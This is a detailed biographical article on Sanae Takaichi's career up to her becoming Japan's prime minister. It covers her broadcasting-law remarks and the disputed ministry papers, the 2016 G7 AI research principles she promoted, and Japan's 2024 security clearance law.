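# Sanae Takaichi's career: from the Matsushita Institute to Prime Minister of Japan

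## Education, first jobs and rise within the party, 1984 to 2014

Sanae Takaichi (born 7 March 1961) is the prime minister of Japan and the first woman to hold the office. She took office on 21 October 2025, 32 years after she first won a seat in parliament. She was still prime minister at the start of December 2026, when Japan Today's *Takaichi says ¥10 mil aid to families of 3 or more children* reported her doubts about a ruling-party plan for family benefits. She leads the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. In Michigan Public's *5 things to know about Sanae Takaichi, Japan's first female prime minister* (2025), the university lecturer Jeffrey Hall calls her "one of the most conservative people in Japan's conservative LDP".

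Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two houses. The House of Representatives, or lower house, is the more powerful. Its members serve for up to four years, but the prime minister can call an election sooner. Members of the House of Councillors, or upper house, serve fixed six-year terms, and half of them are elected every three years. The Diet chooses the prime minister. Each house votes, and if the two cannot agree, the lower house's choice stands. The Diet votes again after every general election for the lower house, which is why Takaichi's official profile, *TAKAICHI Sanae* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan), lists her as both the 104th and the 105th prime minister.

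An LDP politician who wants to be prime minister has to win two votes. The first is for the party presidency, in which the party's Diet members and ordinary members both have a say. The second is in the Diet, and it is a formality unless the LDP lacks a majority and has to find allies. For most of the party's history, factions shaped the first vote. These standing groups of Diet members, each gathered around a senior politician, raised money, bargained for posts and delivered votes.

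Having a parent in politics also helped. The Tokyo Foundation, a policy research institute, estimated some years after the 2005 election that about 40% of the LDP's Diet members were hereditary politicians. The share had been markedly higher before 2005, and it was still higher among those in senior posts. Takaichi's father, however, was an office worker and her mother a police officer, according to BBC's *Meet Japan's drum-playing, Thatcher-loving first female prime minister* (2025), and politics had no part in her upbringing.

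### The Matsushita Institute and Washington

Takaichi graduated from Kobe University with a degree in business administration in March 1984. The next month she entered the Matsushita Institute of Government and Management, a four-year-old private school for future leaders on the coast south of Tokyo. According to Panasonic's *Opening the Matsushita Institute of Government and Management*, the company's founder, Konosuke Matsushita, put 7 billion yen of his own money into the school because he thought Japan needed people trained to develop ideas for the next century and carry them out.

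The Matsushita Institute grants no degree, and it pays its students instead of charging them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Where Japan's next leaders grow* (2002) describes a first year of politics, economics and international relations, along with the tea ceremony, speech-making, debate and physical training that included a 60-mile walk within 24 hours. Students then pursued their own projects for the rest of the fellowship, which at the time lasted four or five years. One studied how cities dispose of sewage and waste, and another spent a year in Washington. By 2000 the institute had cut the course to three years, but the routine was still strict. The Japan Times' *Students schooled in politics not apathy* (2000) describes a 23-year-old student who rose before six, exercised to a radio programme, cleaned around the main gate and then had lectures and policy discussions from nine to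 five.

For someone like Takaichi, the institute was a substitute for a political family. *Nurturing Leaders for Government and Opposition* (2006), a scholarly article on Japan's political schools, argues that the schools exist mainly because the parties failed to recruit beyond dynasties, the bureaucracy and narrow interest groups. The institute gave outsiders, who had no inherited name or local organisation, several years of income, practice in public speaking and a circle of loyal fellow graduates. Hiroshi Nakada, a graduate who became mayor of Yokohama, said in a 2003 speech that the school had given him the confidence to seek office although he came from an ordinary household.

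Graduates won 26 lower house seats in 2003, but according to the article, the institute had taught people to win elections without producing leaders of vision. Takaichi was unusual among graduates as both a woman and an LDP member. Of the institute's 192 alumni in 2002, 21 were women, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that she was the only one of these women in the Diet. Most of the alumni in politics belonged to the Democratic Party of Japan, then the main opposition, and only a few to the LDP.

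While at the institute, she held a fellowship in the United States Congress, in the office of Patricia Schroeder, a Colorado Democrat and prominent feminist. Sources disagree about when it began. The timeline in Nippon.com's *Takaichi Sanae's Path to the LDP Presidency* (2025) gives October 1986. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan gives December 1987 in *TAKAICHI Sanae*, an earlier edition of her official profile, and 1987 in *Sanae TAKAICHI*, the profile it issued when she first joined the cabinet in 2006. The later date fits better with how she reportedly got the fellowship. Westword's *Japan's First Female Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, Learned From a Colorado Trailblazer* reports that she wrote to Schroeder after the congresswoman tearfully announced in Denver that she would not run for president, which was in September 1987.

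The BBC gives a different reason for the choice. Japan and the United States were in a dispute over trade, Schroeder was known as a critic of Japan, and Takaichi wanted to understand how Americans saw her country. Both accounts may be true. She worked in Washington and then, in 1988, in Schroeder's district office in Denver. Her official profile calls her a congressional fellow, while Kip Cheroutes, who was Schroeder's director of communications, remembers an intern who was eager to see how a strong woman politician met people on the streets of Denver. He thinks she learned there how to walk into a shop, shake hands and talk to strangers. He is a former colleague remembering her fondly after nearly forty years, but the profiles that describe her work there give no other detailed account of it.

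Takaichi did not adopt Schroeder's opinions. Cheroutes told Westword that Takaichi's conservative views, if she held them then, never came up, and that Schroeder remarked years later on how far right Takaichi had turned. Takaichi noticed that Americans mixed up Japanese, Chinese and Korean food and languages, and concluded that a Japan unable to defend itself would depend on the whims of an ill-informed American public.

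After completing the institute's course in March 1989, she began to build a career on her American experience, writing books that drew on it, working as a legislative analyst and teaching at a junior college of economics. That year she also began presenting for TV Asahi, where one of her co-hosts was Renho, later a leading opposition politician. She worked for Fuji Television from November 1990 and later anchored a morning information programme there. Her television work lasted only a few years, but Nippon.com's *Takaichi Sanae* (2025) credits it with making her known as a political commentator, and such recognition is much of what candidates without a family seat lack.

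### From independent to Liberal Democrat

Takaichi first ran for office in 1992, for the one upper house seat that Nara Prefecture fills at each election. She lost, but sources disagree about the margin. Sheila Smith, a Japan specialist interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding Takaichi Sanae*, says that she lost narrowly, while *Takaichi Sanae* calls the result a drubbing. An often repeated count gives Mitsuo Hattori 162 votes and Takaichi 137.

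That count cannot come from the public election, because only 313 people were entitled to take part and Nara has more than a million voters today. It looks like a ballot within the local LDP to choose a candidate for the seat, which Hattori's father had decided not to contest again. If so, Takaichi narrowly lost the nomination to a politician's son, ran anyway as an independent and did badly, which would reconcile the accounts.

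A year later, in July 1993, she ran for the lower house, again as an independent, and came first in Nara. The electoral system helped her because each district then elected several members, so a well-known candidate could win with a modest share of the vote and no party backing. Shinzo Abe, a future prime minister and the most important ally of her career, won his first seat in the same election, which put the LDP out of government for the first time since 1955.

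A reform in 1994 made it harder to stand as an independent. It replaced the old districts with a mix of single-seat districts and regional party lists, which favoured candidates of large parties. Takaichi joined a small party called the Liberals that year, and in December she moved with it into the New Frontier Party, a merger of opposition groups that aimed to replace the LDP in power. She won the new Nara 1st district for the party in October 1996.

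The LDP was back in government but had fallen short of a majority in the lower house, and its secretary-general, Koichi Kato, was looking for opposition members willing to switch parties. Takaichi agreed and joined the LDP within about ten weeks of the election. One account dates her move to 5 November 1996, while *Takaichi Sanae's Path to the LDP Presidency* gives December. She may have agreed in November and joined formally the following month.

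Her former colleagues were furious. They complained that people had voted for her to keep the LDP out, and that she had given it their votes. The complaint is fair, since her constituents had no chance to approve the change of party beforehand. The political reason for switching is easy to see. Smith points out that the LDP was regaining popularity while the New Frontier Party, which dissolved at the end of 1997, was losing its appeal.

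The voters of Nara 1st could not vote on Takaichi's move to the LDP for seven years. In the 2000 election, the party ran another candidate in the district and put her at the top of its regional list, which made her return to the Diet all but certain. She ran in the district for the LDP in November 2003 and lost to Sumio Mabuchi of the Democratic Party of Japan. Her loss is weak evidence that voters were punishing her for the move, because the Democrats gained seats across the country that year.

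### Vice-minister, professor, minister

In the LDP, Takaichi joined the Seiwakai, a right-leaning faction led by Yoshiro Mori and later by Abe. Mori, who was prime minister in 2000 and 2001, took a particular interest in her career. She rose by the usual steps, becoming a parliamentary vice-minister at the trade and industry ministry in 1998 and chair of the lower house committee on education and science in January 2001. In October 2002 she returned to the ministry, by then the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, as senior vice-minister, the rank below minister.

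Her 2003 defeat interrupted her career in parliament. She became a professor of economics at Kinki University in April 2004, and a fight within the LDP later led to her return. Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi wanted to privatise the post office, which was also an enormous savings bank, but some LDP members helped vote down the bill in the upper house on 8 August 2005. Koizumi immediately dissolved the lower house. He withdrew the party's backing from the lower-house rebels and ran new candidates, called "assassins" by the press, against them.

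Takaichi was one of these candidates. She moved to the neighbouring Nara 2nd district and won it in September 2005. Many of the others were women too. In *二〇〇五年小泉首相の下で実施された衆議院議員選挙における女性自民党候補の多様性増大について*, Iwamoto counts 26 women who ran for the LDP in that election, all of whom won. Across all parties, 43 women were elected, finally passing the 39 elected in the first postwar election, but they were still less than a tenth of the 480 members.

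Abe succeeded Koizumi in September 2006 and brought Takaichi into the cabinet as a minister of state. Her profile from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists her responsibilities as science and technology, innovation, food safety, gender equality, social affairs, Okinawa, and the Northern Territories, which are islands that Russia holds and Japan claims. She worked from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and her job was to coordinate policies shared by several ministries rather than to run one. The innovation post was new and ended when she left it a year later. Its main product was Innovation 25, a long-term strategy for science and technology to 2025, which the cabinet adopted in June 2007.

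Takaichi returned to the economy ministry as a vice-minister in August 2008, serving under Prime Minister Yasuo Fukuda and then Taro Aso. The LDP lost power in an election a year later. Takaichi lost her district but kept a seat through the regional list, and she won the district back in December 2012, when the LDP returned to power under Abe.

### The Policy Research Council and the alliance with Abe

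Abe then made her chair of the Policy Research Council, one of the most powerful jobs in the party. She was the first woman to hold it. By long custom, an LDP cabinet does not send legislation to the Diet until the party has approved it, starting with the council. Officials take a draft to one of the council's divisions, each covering roughly one ministry's field, and the members there question it and ask for changes. The draft then goes to the council's senior board and on to the party's General Council for final consent. After that, the party expects its members in the Diet to vote for the bill, so much of the argument is over before the public debate begins. The chair presides over this process, deals with disputes that the divisions cannot settle and is in charge of the election manifesto.

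In January 2013, soon after taking the post, Takaichi recommended that Abe issue a statement of his own to replace the Murayama Statement. Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama had issued that statement in 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Japan's surrender, to apologise for the "tremendous damage and suffering" that Japan caused through "colonial rule and aggression". Later governments had upheld it.

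She got about half of what she wanted. Abe published a new statement in August 2015, on the eve of the seventieth anniversary of the end of the war, and argued that future generations should not have to go on apologising. But he also said that the apologies of earlier governments, including Murayama's, would stand. State media in China and North Korea criticised the statement anyway.

Her first term ended in September 2014, when Abe made her Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications. The second began in October 2021 under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who had just beaten her in the party leadership contest, and lasted until August 2022. At the start of that term she oversaw the manifesto for the lower house election of 31 October 2021, which raised the prospect of spending 2% of national income or more on defence, about double the customary level. *Takaichi Sanae* notes that she openly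 opposed some of Kishida's policies, both in this post and later as his economic security minister, and that this weakened her standing in the party somewhat.

Smith describes Abe as Takaichi's political mentor, and their views on defence and foreign policy were very close. Like him, she wants to loosen the constitution's limits on Japan's armed forces. She also favours "Abenomics", his programme of high public spending and cheap borrowing, although she admires Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, who disliked both. On social questions she is a traditionalist. She wants to keep the throne for men of the male line, and she opposes same-sex marriage and separate surnames for married couples. She has regularly visited the Yasukuni Shrine in Tokyo, which honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. On 15 August 2007, the anniversary of Japan's surrender, she was the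 only member of Abe's cabinet to go. Her views on women's work are less clearly traditionalist. In her 2025 leadership campaign she proposed making babysitters' fees partly tax-deductible and giving tax breaks to companies that provide childcare. The BBC quotes her as saying that her own experience of nursing and caregiving had made her more determined to reduce the number of people who have to leave their jobs.

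## Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications: broadcasting and AI principles

Takaichi ran the Communications ministry twice, from September 2014 to August 2017 and from September 2019 to September 2020. The ministry's 2023 recruitment brochure lists duties ranging from the basic organisation of the state and the system of local government to firefighting and information technology. The ministry also oversees election law and licenses television and radio stations, which must renew their licences every five years. The minister, usually a serving party politician, has sole authority over broadcasting supervision, which most large democracies leave to a commission with some independence from the government.

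### The fairness rule and the power of suspension

Under Article 4 of the Broadcast Act, programmes must not harm public safety or good morals, must be politically fair, must report without distorting the facts, and must present disputed questions from as many angles as possible. The article sets no penalty, but under Article 76 of the Radio Act, the communications minister can order a station off the air for up to three months, or limit its hours, frequencies or power, if its operator breaks either act. If the operator ignores the order, the minister can cancel the licence.

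For half a century, officials told the Diet that they judged political fairness across a broadcaster's whole output rather than programme by programme. For example, a station could show only the prime minister's press conference at seven o'clock if it carried the other parties' comments at nine.

Takaichi added to this answer on 12 May 2015, when Masahito Fujikawa, an LDP member of the upper house, asked her in committee whether a single programme could be unfair by itself. She said that it could in extreme cases, and gave two examples. One was a special programme, during an election campaign or shortly before it, that focused at length on one candidate and clearly damaged the fairness of the election. The other was a programme about an issue dividing the nation that left out one political view and spent a considerable time supporting another. She called this a supplementary explanation of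 the existing policy. Officials who searched the newspapers and the web the next day found no report of it.

The controversy came nine months later, on 8 February 2016, when Soichiro Okuno of the opposition Democratic Party of Japan challenged the new wording in the lower house Budget Committee. Takaichi replied that Article 4 was a legal norm and not merely an ethical one, so the ministry could issue formal guidance to a broadcaster that broke it. She said she could not promise that the government would do nothing if the broadcaster kept repeating the offence and did not improve at all, and she named suspension under Article 76 as a possible response. Four days later the ministry published a "unified government view" in which it repeated her two examples and denied any change of policy. Officials argued that a broadcaster's whole output is a collection of single programmes, so judging the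 whole had always meant looking at each one.

### Ethical standard or binding rule

Abe and his chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, said that she had only stated the obvious. Stop! Secrecy Law Joint Action (2016), a coalition of 13 groups that included lawyers, trade unionists, scholars and journalists, demanded that she retract the remarks and resign. It argued that Article 4 is an ethical standard that broadcasters apply to themselves. Article 21 of the Constitution protects freedom of expression, and Article 1 of the Broadcast Act promises broadcasters autonomy, partly in reaction to the state's control of news before and during the war. The coalition argued that if the government could enforce Article 4, it would be deciding whether criticism of itself was fair. It added that broadcasters already had their own watchdog, the Broadcasting Ethics and Program Improvement Organization,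 whose non-binding findings they took seriously.

The government's reading has support in the text of the Broadcast Act. Article 4 sets out what broadcasters "must" do, and Article 76 covers any breach of the Act, without an exception for programme standards. As early as 1960, two legal writers accepted that Article 76 seemed on its face to cover such breaches, but doubted that a minister could use it over programme content, because the Constitution protects expression.

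Officials have not always read the law as Takaichi did. Yoshihiro Sasada's study of Diet debates on the subject, *番組編集準則の政府解釈の変遷* (2019), found that their position changed step by step. In 1950, while the Diet was considering the law, the official in charge said that the government would not censor or supervise programmes. In the early 1960s the posts ministry, which then regulated broadcasting, thought that the standards had little more than moral force. In 1977 an official told the Diet that it was practically impossible to punish a station over a programme.

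The change began in 1985. The prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, wanted action over sex on late-night television, and then over a TV Asahi report on an assault on schoolgirls. The programme's director had arranged the assault. The posts minister sent TV Asahi a written warning, the first any station had received about a particular programme. In 1993 a newspaper reported that TV Asahi's head of news had spoken of directing coverage to help bring about a government without the LDP. The ministry eventually found no breach of the fairness rule, but one of its senior officials told the Diet that the ministry was the final judge of political fairness. By 1996 another senior official was saying that breaching the programme standards broke the law, and that Article 76 applied.

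The threat of suspension was about 20 years old when Takaichi repeated it. The official who first set out the whole-output test, in 1964, had also allowed in passing for an extreme case. Takaichi added a description of such cases, which is the weakest part of her position. Sasada points out that the government has never defined a broadcaster's "whole output", or said whether it judges the fairness of an election from the point of view of voters or of candidates. Much of political journalism also concerns issues that divide the nation, and the minister who decides whether a station has been one-sided has a side in those disputes. Takaichi never ordered a suspension. Her critics feared that the threat alone would make producers more cautious, which is plausible but hard to measure.

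### The ministry's papers

On 2 March 2023 Hiroyuki Konishi, a member of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, released internal ministry papers on the origin of the 2015 wording. He claimed they showed Abe's government pressing the ministry to change its interpretation of the law (The Japan Times, 2023). Takaichi, by then minister for economic security, called them a fabrication. The next day, according to The Japan Times, she pledged to quit as a lawmaker if they proved authentic. On 7 March the ministry published all 78 pages and confirmed that they were its official documents.

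The papers, *「政治的公平」に関する放送法の解釈について*, begin with a telephone call in November 2014 from the office of Yosuke Isozaki, a special adviser to Abe. Isozaki disliked *Sunday Morning*, a programme on the TBS network, and complained that its commentators all took the same line. He had made a similar complaint in the Diet in 2007 about a lunchtime show with only opposition guests, and had received the usual answer that fairness was judged across a broadcaster's whole output. This time he told officials to work out when a single programme could be unfair.

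The officials' first examples were too extreme to restrain anyone, such as a programme that urged viewers, on the eve of an election, to vote for a particular party. According to the notes, Isozaki told the officials that resisting would do them no good, and he later wrote a draft himself. In January 2015, after seven meetings, the two sides settled on a text that the officials regarded as the most they could accept. Makiko Yamada, one of Abe's own secretaries, was appalled. According to the notes, she warned that every news organisation would become timid and asked whether this was not the suppression of speech. But Abe was in favour when Isozaki briefed him in March.

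Four entries directly concern Takaichi:

- **13 February 2015.** Officials brief her for 15 minutes. She asks whether TV Asahi, where she had once been a presenter, has any fair programmes at all. She thinks that the proposed answer about single programmes may be hard to defend, but tells the officials to let Abe's office know that she will prepare to give it.
- **6 March.** She asks, "Are we really doing this?" She worries about an all-out war with commercial broadcasters just as the government is about to bring in its security bills, and wants to speak to Abe.
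- **9 March.** An official passes on an account of her telephone call with Abe, who told her that the existing interpretation of the law was wrong.
- **13 March.** Yamada reports that Takaichi seems to have telephoned either Abe or another of his secretaries, Takaya Imai.

If the notes are accurate, Takaichi neither started the plan nor was very enthusiastic about it. The notes were damaging because she denied that the briefing and the call with Abe had happened.

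The ministry's inquiry did not resolve this. In its first report, on 10 March 2023, it identified the writers of 22 of the 48 files but could not identify those of the other 26. Of the four entries about Takaichi, only the first has a known writer. The ministry also found no evidence that anyone had checked any of the files with the people whose words they record.

In a second report a week later, the ministry judged it very likely that she had received a briefing about broadcasting on 13 February. The writer of the note had no clear memory of it, but reasoned that he or she worked conscientiously and would not have left such a record without reason. The others present varied in how much they remembered, but none of them recalled telling her that the interpretation was going to change. Nobody could confirm the telephone calls. Isozaki acknowledged that he had suggested a supplementary explanation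 and exchanged drafts with the ministry, but the officials denied that he had forced them to change the interpretation.

The ministry issued a further update on 22 March. According to a Twitter user's note quoting the update in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), the ministry could not confirm whether a briefing specifically on Article 4 had taken place, or whether the record of it was accurate.

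Takaichi's word "fabrication" could mean that the papers were forgeries, which the ministry disproved within days, or that officials had attributed statements to her that she never made, which nobody has proved or disproved. She took the second position and kept both her seat and her cabinet post.

The evidence on the wider question of who shaped the policy is stronger and does not depend on the four disputed entries. The two examples Takaichi gave the Diet in May 2015 match, almost word for word, the text that Isozaki and the officials had agreed in January. Fujikawa's questions also closely follow a list that Isozaki's office sent to the ministry in March. Isozaki, an adviser to the prime minister, therefore had a large part in writing both the questions and Takaichi's answers, whatever she knew about it at the time.

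### Takamatsu and the eight AI principles

Less than three months after her remarks about suspension, Takaichi chaired a meeting on a different part of her job. On 29 and 30 April 2016 the communications ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies met in Takamatsu, on the island of Shikoku, for the first time in 21 years. ChatGPT was still more than six years away. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a single page that Japan circulated at the meeting, officials set out eight principles for the research and development of AI:

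1. **Transparency:** people can explain and verify how the system behaves.
2. **User assistance:** the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
3. **Controllability:** humans can control the system.
4. **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
5. **Safety:** the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users or third parties.
6. **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
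7. **Ethics:** developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

The page is about AI systems connected to networks. It lists controllability and safety as separate principles, and a system can have one without the other. A self-driving car that obeys every command but runs over a pedestrian is controllable but not safe, while one that ignores an order to stop but has never hit anybody has been safe so far but is not controllable. The ministry asked developers to "ensure" that humans could control the system, but only to "give consideration" to safety. It did not explain on the page how they should do either.

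Takaichi proposed that the G7 should lead international discussions towards non-binding guidelines, but she did not ask the other ministers to adopt the principles. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation by a ministry official, records that the other countries agreed to her proposal. Takaichi herself told reporters after the first day that she had general support for further discussion, according to The Japan Times.

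The other delegations seem to have been supportive but not especially interested. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), a transcript of the closing session, shows Takaichi discussing AI at some length, including the prospect that it would one day match human intelligence. The seven other heads of delegation then made opening remarks, mostly about internet access, the free flow of data and the digital economy, and none mentioned AI. When a reporter asked the British minister, Ed Vaizey, about the eight principles, he called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said that Britain would like to help refine them.

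### From Takamatsu to the OECD

In 2016 the ministry also set up a panel of experts from industry and universities, the Conference toward AI Network Society. The panel completed its draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017, just before Takaichi left office. The draft kept the eight principles and added a ninth, collaboration, which asks developers to consider whether their systems can connect and work with others. It extended the safety principle to cover damage to property. But it weakened the controllability principle, which developers now had only to "pay attention to". This is consistent with the panel's stated wish to avoid burdening them excessively.

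When G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they described their AI work as building on the debate that had begun in Takamatsu. A month later the ministry and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, held a conference on AI in Paris. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20, a larger group of major economies than the G7, agreed on its own at a summit in Osaka that June. In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, Sakamura (2023) presents both sets of principles as results of the discussions that followed Japan's proposal in Takamatsu.

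That order of events is right, but it does not show how much the first text influenced the later ones. Takaichi's strongest claim to credit is that she put the subject on the agenda. As chair, she chose to press it, and the press conference suggests that no other minister would have done so. The ministry's officials and its panel did the detailed work and deserve most of the credit for the content.

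Her claim to the OECD AI Principles is weaker. The OECD's own expert group began work in 2018, and governments negotiated the result well after she had left the ministry. The OECD's principles share transparency, security, safety and accountability with the Japanese list, but these ideas were common by then, and AI researchers had published similar ones in the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017.

Takaichi's own account is fairly modest. In *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Takaichi, 2026), a message that a vice-minister read out for her in Tokyo on 15 March 2026, she recalled that she had proposed international discussions on AI's effects and on principles for developing it, "leading to the compilation of the 'AI R&D Guidelines'". She did not mention the OECD AI Principles, and she credited Japan, not herself, with the work that followed, including the Hiroshima AI Process,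 the G7's effort from 2023 to agree rules for generative AI. However, she left out that the 2017 guidelines were only a draft.

### The second term

Takaichi returned to the ministry in September 2019 and was soon at odds with a broadcaster again. She pressed NHK, the public broadcaster, to cut its costs and the fee it charges households with a television. The ministry had some leverage because NHK needed its approval to stream programmes online. In the spring of 2020 she became responsible for the government's pandemic payment of 100,000 yen to every resident, which local governments had to deliver. People could apply online with their national identity cards, but many town halls had to check the applications against their own records by hand, and some stopped accepting online applications. Takaichi proposed that everyone register a bank account with the government, linked to their identity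 number, so that it could pay people faster next time.

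## Minister for Economic Security: security clearances and AI policy

On 10 August 2022 Kishida moved Takaichi from the Policy Research Council into his cabinet as minister for economic security, where she served until 1 October 2024. Economic security means protecting a country's supply chains, infrastructure, technology and sensitive information from pressure or theft by other states. Takayuki Kobayashi, a former finance ministry official, had held the post since October 2021, although some profiles call Takaichi the first economic security minister. In an interview with The Japan Times (2021), Kobayashi reassured companies that "the basic principle is that business is free". Takaichi, by contrast, told reporters at the start of her term, including The Japan Times (2022), that she had no specific country in mind, but that Japan had to keep a close eye on those that could affect its economic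 security, "including China".

### The post and its limits

Like Takaichi's first cabinet post in 2006, this was a coordinating job, and other ministries kept their powers over industry, energy and telecommunications. Her main instrument was the Economic Security Promotion Act, which the Diet had passed in May 2022, under Kobayashi. It has four parts. The government subsidises companies to secure supplies of critical products, such as semiconductors, batteries and antibiotics. It funds research with the private sector on sensitive technologies, and it can keep patent applications secret. It also screens important equipment before power companies, banks and other operators of essential services install it or hire outsiders to maintain it. *Establishment of a Security Clearance System in the Economic Security Sector* (Suzuki, 2024) explains that the screening is meant to stop anyone abroad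 from using that equipment to disrupt the service.

The act took effect in stages, so much of the work of starting these schemes fell to Takaichi. Screening began in May 2024. That month the Diet extended it to ports, after a ransomware attack in 2023 had stopped container handling at Nagoya for more than two days. On 7 November 2025, as prime minister, she ordered a study of changes to the act that would make it easier for Japan to support ports and other projects overseas, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Orders Study to Revise Economic Security Law* (2025). She also asked for better security for medical infrastructure, according to her remarks that day in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Council for the Promotion of Economic Security*.

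Takaichi publicly criticised Prime Minister Kishida while serving in his cabinet, and he kept her in the post. In December 2022 Kishida told the ruling parties to consider raising taxes by about 1 trillion yen to help pay for defence. Takaichi wrote on Twitter that she could not understand why he would say something that might discourage companies from raising wages. When reporters asked about the criticism, she replied that he had the authority to appoint ministers and that if he removed her, "that can't be helped", according to Jiji Press' *高市氏、「罷免仕方ない」 防衛増税への批判巡り* (2022).

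The search for defence money led to another disagreement. In August 2023 an LDP team began to consider abolishing the law that requires the government to own at least a third of Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), the former state telephone monopoly. Abolishing it would have allowed the government to sell its stake, which The Japan Times (2023) valued at more than 4 trillion yen. Takaichi warned that a sale could leave Japan's telecommunications network vulnerable to China.

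The party moved partway towards her position. Bloomberg's *Japan's LDP Seeks to Keep Checks on Foreign Ownership of NTT* (2023) reported that in December the team still wanted to abolish the law, but did not urge a sale and proposed to keep controls on foreign ownership through a different law. Jiji Press' *NTT法の廃止見送り 総務省、改正案提出へ* (2025) reported that the Communications ministry decided in January 2025 to keep the NTT law, including the duty to hold shares. It is hard to say how much Takaichi's warning contributed, since NTT's rivals SoftBank, KDDI and Rakuten had also campaigned to keep the law, but because NTT still owns assets from its days as a monopoly.

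### The case for security clearances

Takaichi's largest project as minister was a law on security clearances, which are official findings that a person can be trusted with secret government information. Japan already had a clearance system under the 2013 Act on the Protection of Specially Designated Secrets, which covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Nearly everyone cleared under it was an official.

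Much economic information, such as a weakness in the supply of a vital component, did not fit the four fields. The 2013 act also covered only the most sensitive secrets. Many countries grade secrets as top secret, secret or confidential, and Suzuki notes that the act protected nothing at the confidential level.

In February 2023 Takaichi chaired a meeting of senior officials that agreed to review how the government protected information. According to the Cabinet Secretariat (2023), the review was meant to create business opportunities abroad for Japanese industry and make cooperation with allies smoother. Takaichi made the business case in an interview with The Japan Times later that year, saying that Japanese companies could not "make major inroads" in fields such as advanced chips and cybersecurity without a clearance law, though she did not name any company that stood to benefit.

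The lower house passed the bill in April 2024, and the upper house enacted it on 10 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Diet Enacts Security Clearance Bill* reports that the largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democratic Party, voted for it along with the LDP and its coalition partner, Komeito. Konishi, who had released the broadcasting papers the year before, was a member of the Constitutional Democratic Party. By the time the law came into force on 16 May 2025, Takaichi had left the cabinet and her successor, Minoru Kiuchi, was responsible for it.

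### How the clearance law works

The law appears in English in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024). It starts with information, because nobody can apply for a clearance in the abstract. The head of a ministry or agency may designate information as secret if it meets three conditions:

- It concerns the protection of essential services or the supply chains of critical products. This includes defensive plans, weak points, innovative technology and related information from foreign governments.
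- It is not public.
- Its disclosure could damage national security, so that it needs special secrecy.

According to Suzuki, the government gave examples during the Diet debates such as intelligence about cyberattacks on infrastructure and the results of joint semiconductor research with other countries. Information that the 2013 act already covers stays under that act. A designation lasts up to five years, and the ministry can renew it for a total of up to 30 years. Longer designations need the cabinet's approval and cannot exceed 60 years, except for a few categories, such as the identity of human sources.

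A ministry can share designated information with a company that has secure premises and equipment and whose work contributes to national security, for example by fixing a weak point. The two sign a contract that specifies which employees will handle the information, who will be in charge of protecting it and what training the staff will receive. The ministry cannot simply declare a company's existing research secret under the law. It can designate the results of future research in advance only if the company has agreed to do that research for the ministry.

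Each employee who will handle the information then needs a clearance, as do officials. Ministers, vice-ministers and special advisers to the prime minister are exempt. The Cabinet Office normally carries out the investigation, which covers seven subjects:

1. links to espionage or sabotage against essential services and supply chains, or to terrorism against them
2. criminal and disciplinary record
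3. past mishandling of information
4. drug abuse
5. mental disorders
6. drinking habits
7. debts and other finances.

Under the first heading, investigators also record the names, birth dates, addresses, and current and past nationalities of the person's spouse, parents, children and siblings, the spouse's parents and children, and anyone else in the household.

Suppose an engineer at a private company writes control software for power stations. The economy ministry learns that foreign hackers have found a flaw in the software, designates the details as secret and asks the company to repair it. The company signs a contract and nominates the engineer. She receives a notice of the seven subjects of the investigation and consents to it. Officials question her, and may question her acquaintances and ask public offices or private organisations for reports. Her brother has become an American citizen,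 so they record his old and new nationalities. The Cabinet Office sends its findings and opinion to the ministry, which makes the decision.

If she passes, she can read the details and start work. Her clearance is good for ten years unless something raises new doubts about her, and another ministry can rely on the same investigation. If she fails, the ministry tells her the reasons unless this would hamper its assessments, and she can file a written complaint. The ministry tells the company that she failed, but the law does not provide for telling it why.

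An employee who learns the secret must keep it even after changing jobs. If she deliberately gives the details to a customer to help her company win an order, she faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million yen, or both, and a court can also fine the company. If she carelessly leaks them, the maximum is one year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen. Someone who hacks into her computer to obtain them for a foreign country faces the same maximum as a deliberate leaker, and someone who incites her to leak them faces up to three years in prison. The maximum for leaking under the 2013 act is ten years.

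This design only partly fits Takaichi's argument about contracts abroad. A company cannot get its staff cleared just to bid for secret work in the United States, because a Japanese ministry must first have designated information to share with them. Foreign governments also decide whether to accept a Japanese clearance. The law makes agreements to accept them easier to reach, since Japan can now protect a kind of secret that it had no system for before. The Japan Times reported in July 2024 that the law brought Japan into line with the other G7 democracies and would help companies join international research.

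### Privacy and pressure on employees

The same report called the privacy of the people under investigation an unsolved problem. Investigators ask about mental illness, alcohol and debt, which most employees would not discuss with their employer, let alone the state. Relatives have even less protection, because the law requires consent only from the person who needs the clearance, not from the parents or siblings whose details go into the file.

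The law's main safeguard is that nobody has to undergo an investigation. The government may use what it learns only to protect the secret information, with a few exceptions, such as when it finds grounds for disciplining an official. A company may use the result only to protect that information, and nobody may penalise an employee for filing a complaint. The government must also report to the Diet every year on how many secrets it designated and how it ran the assessments.

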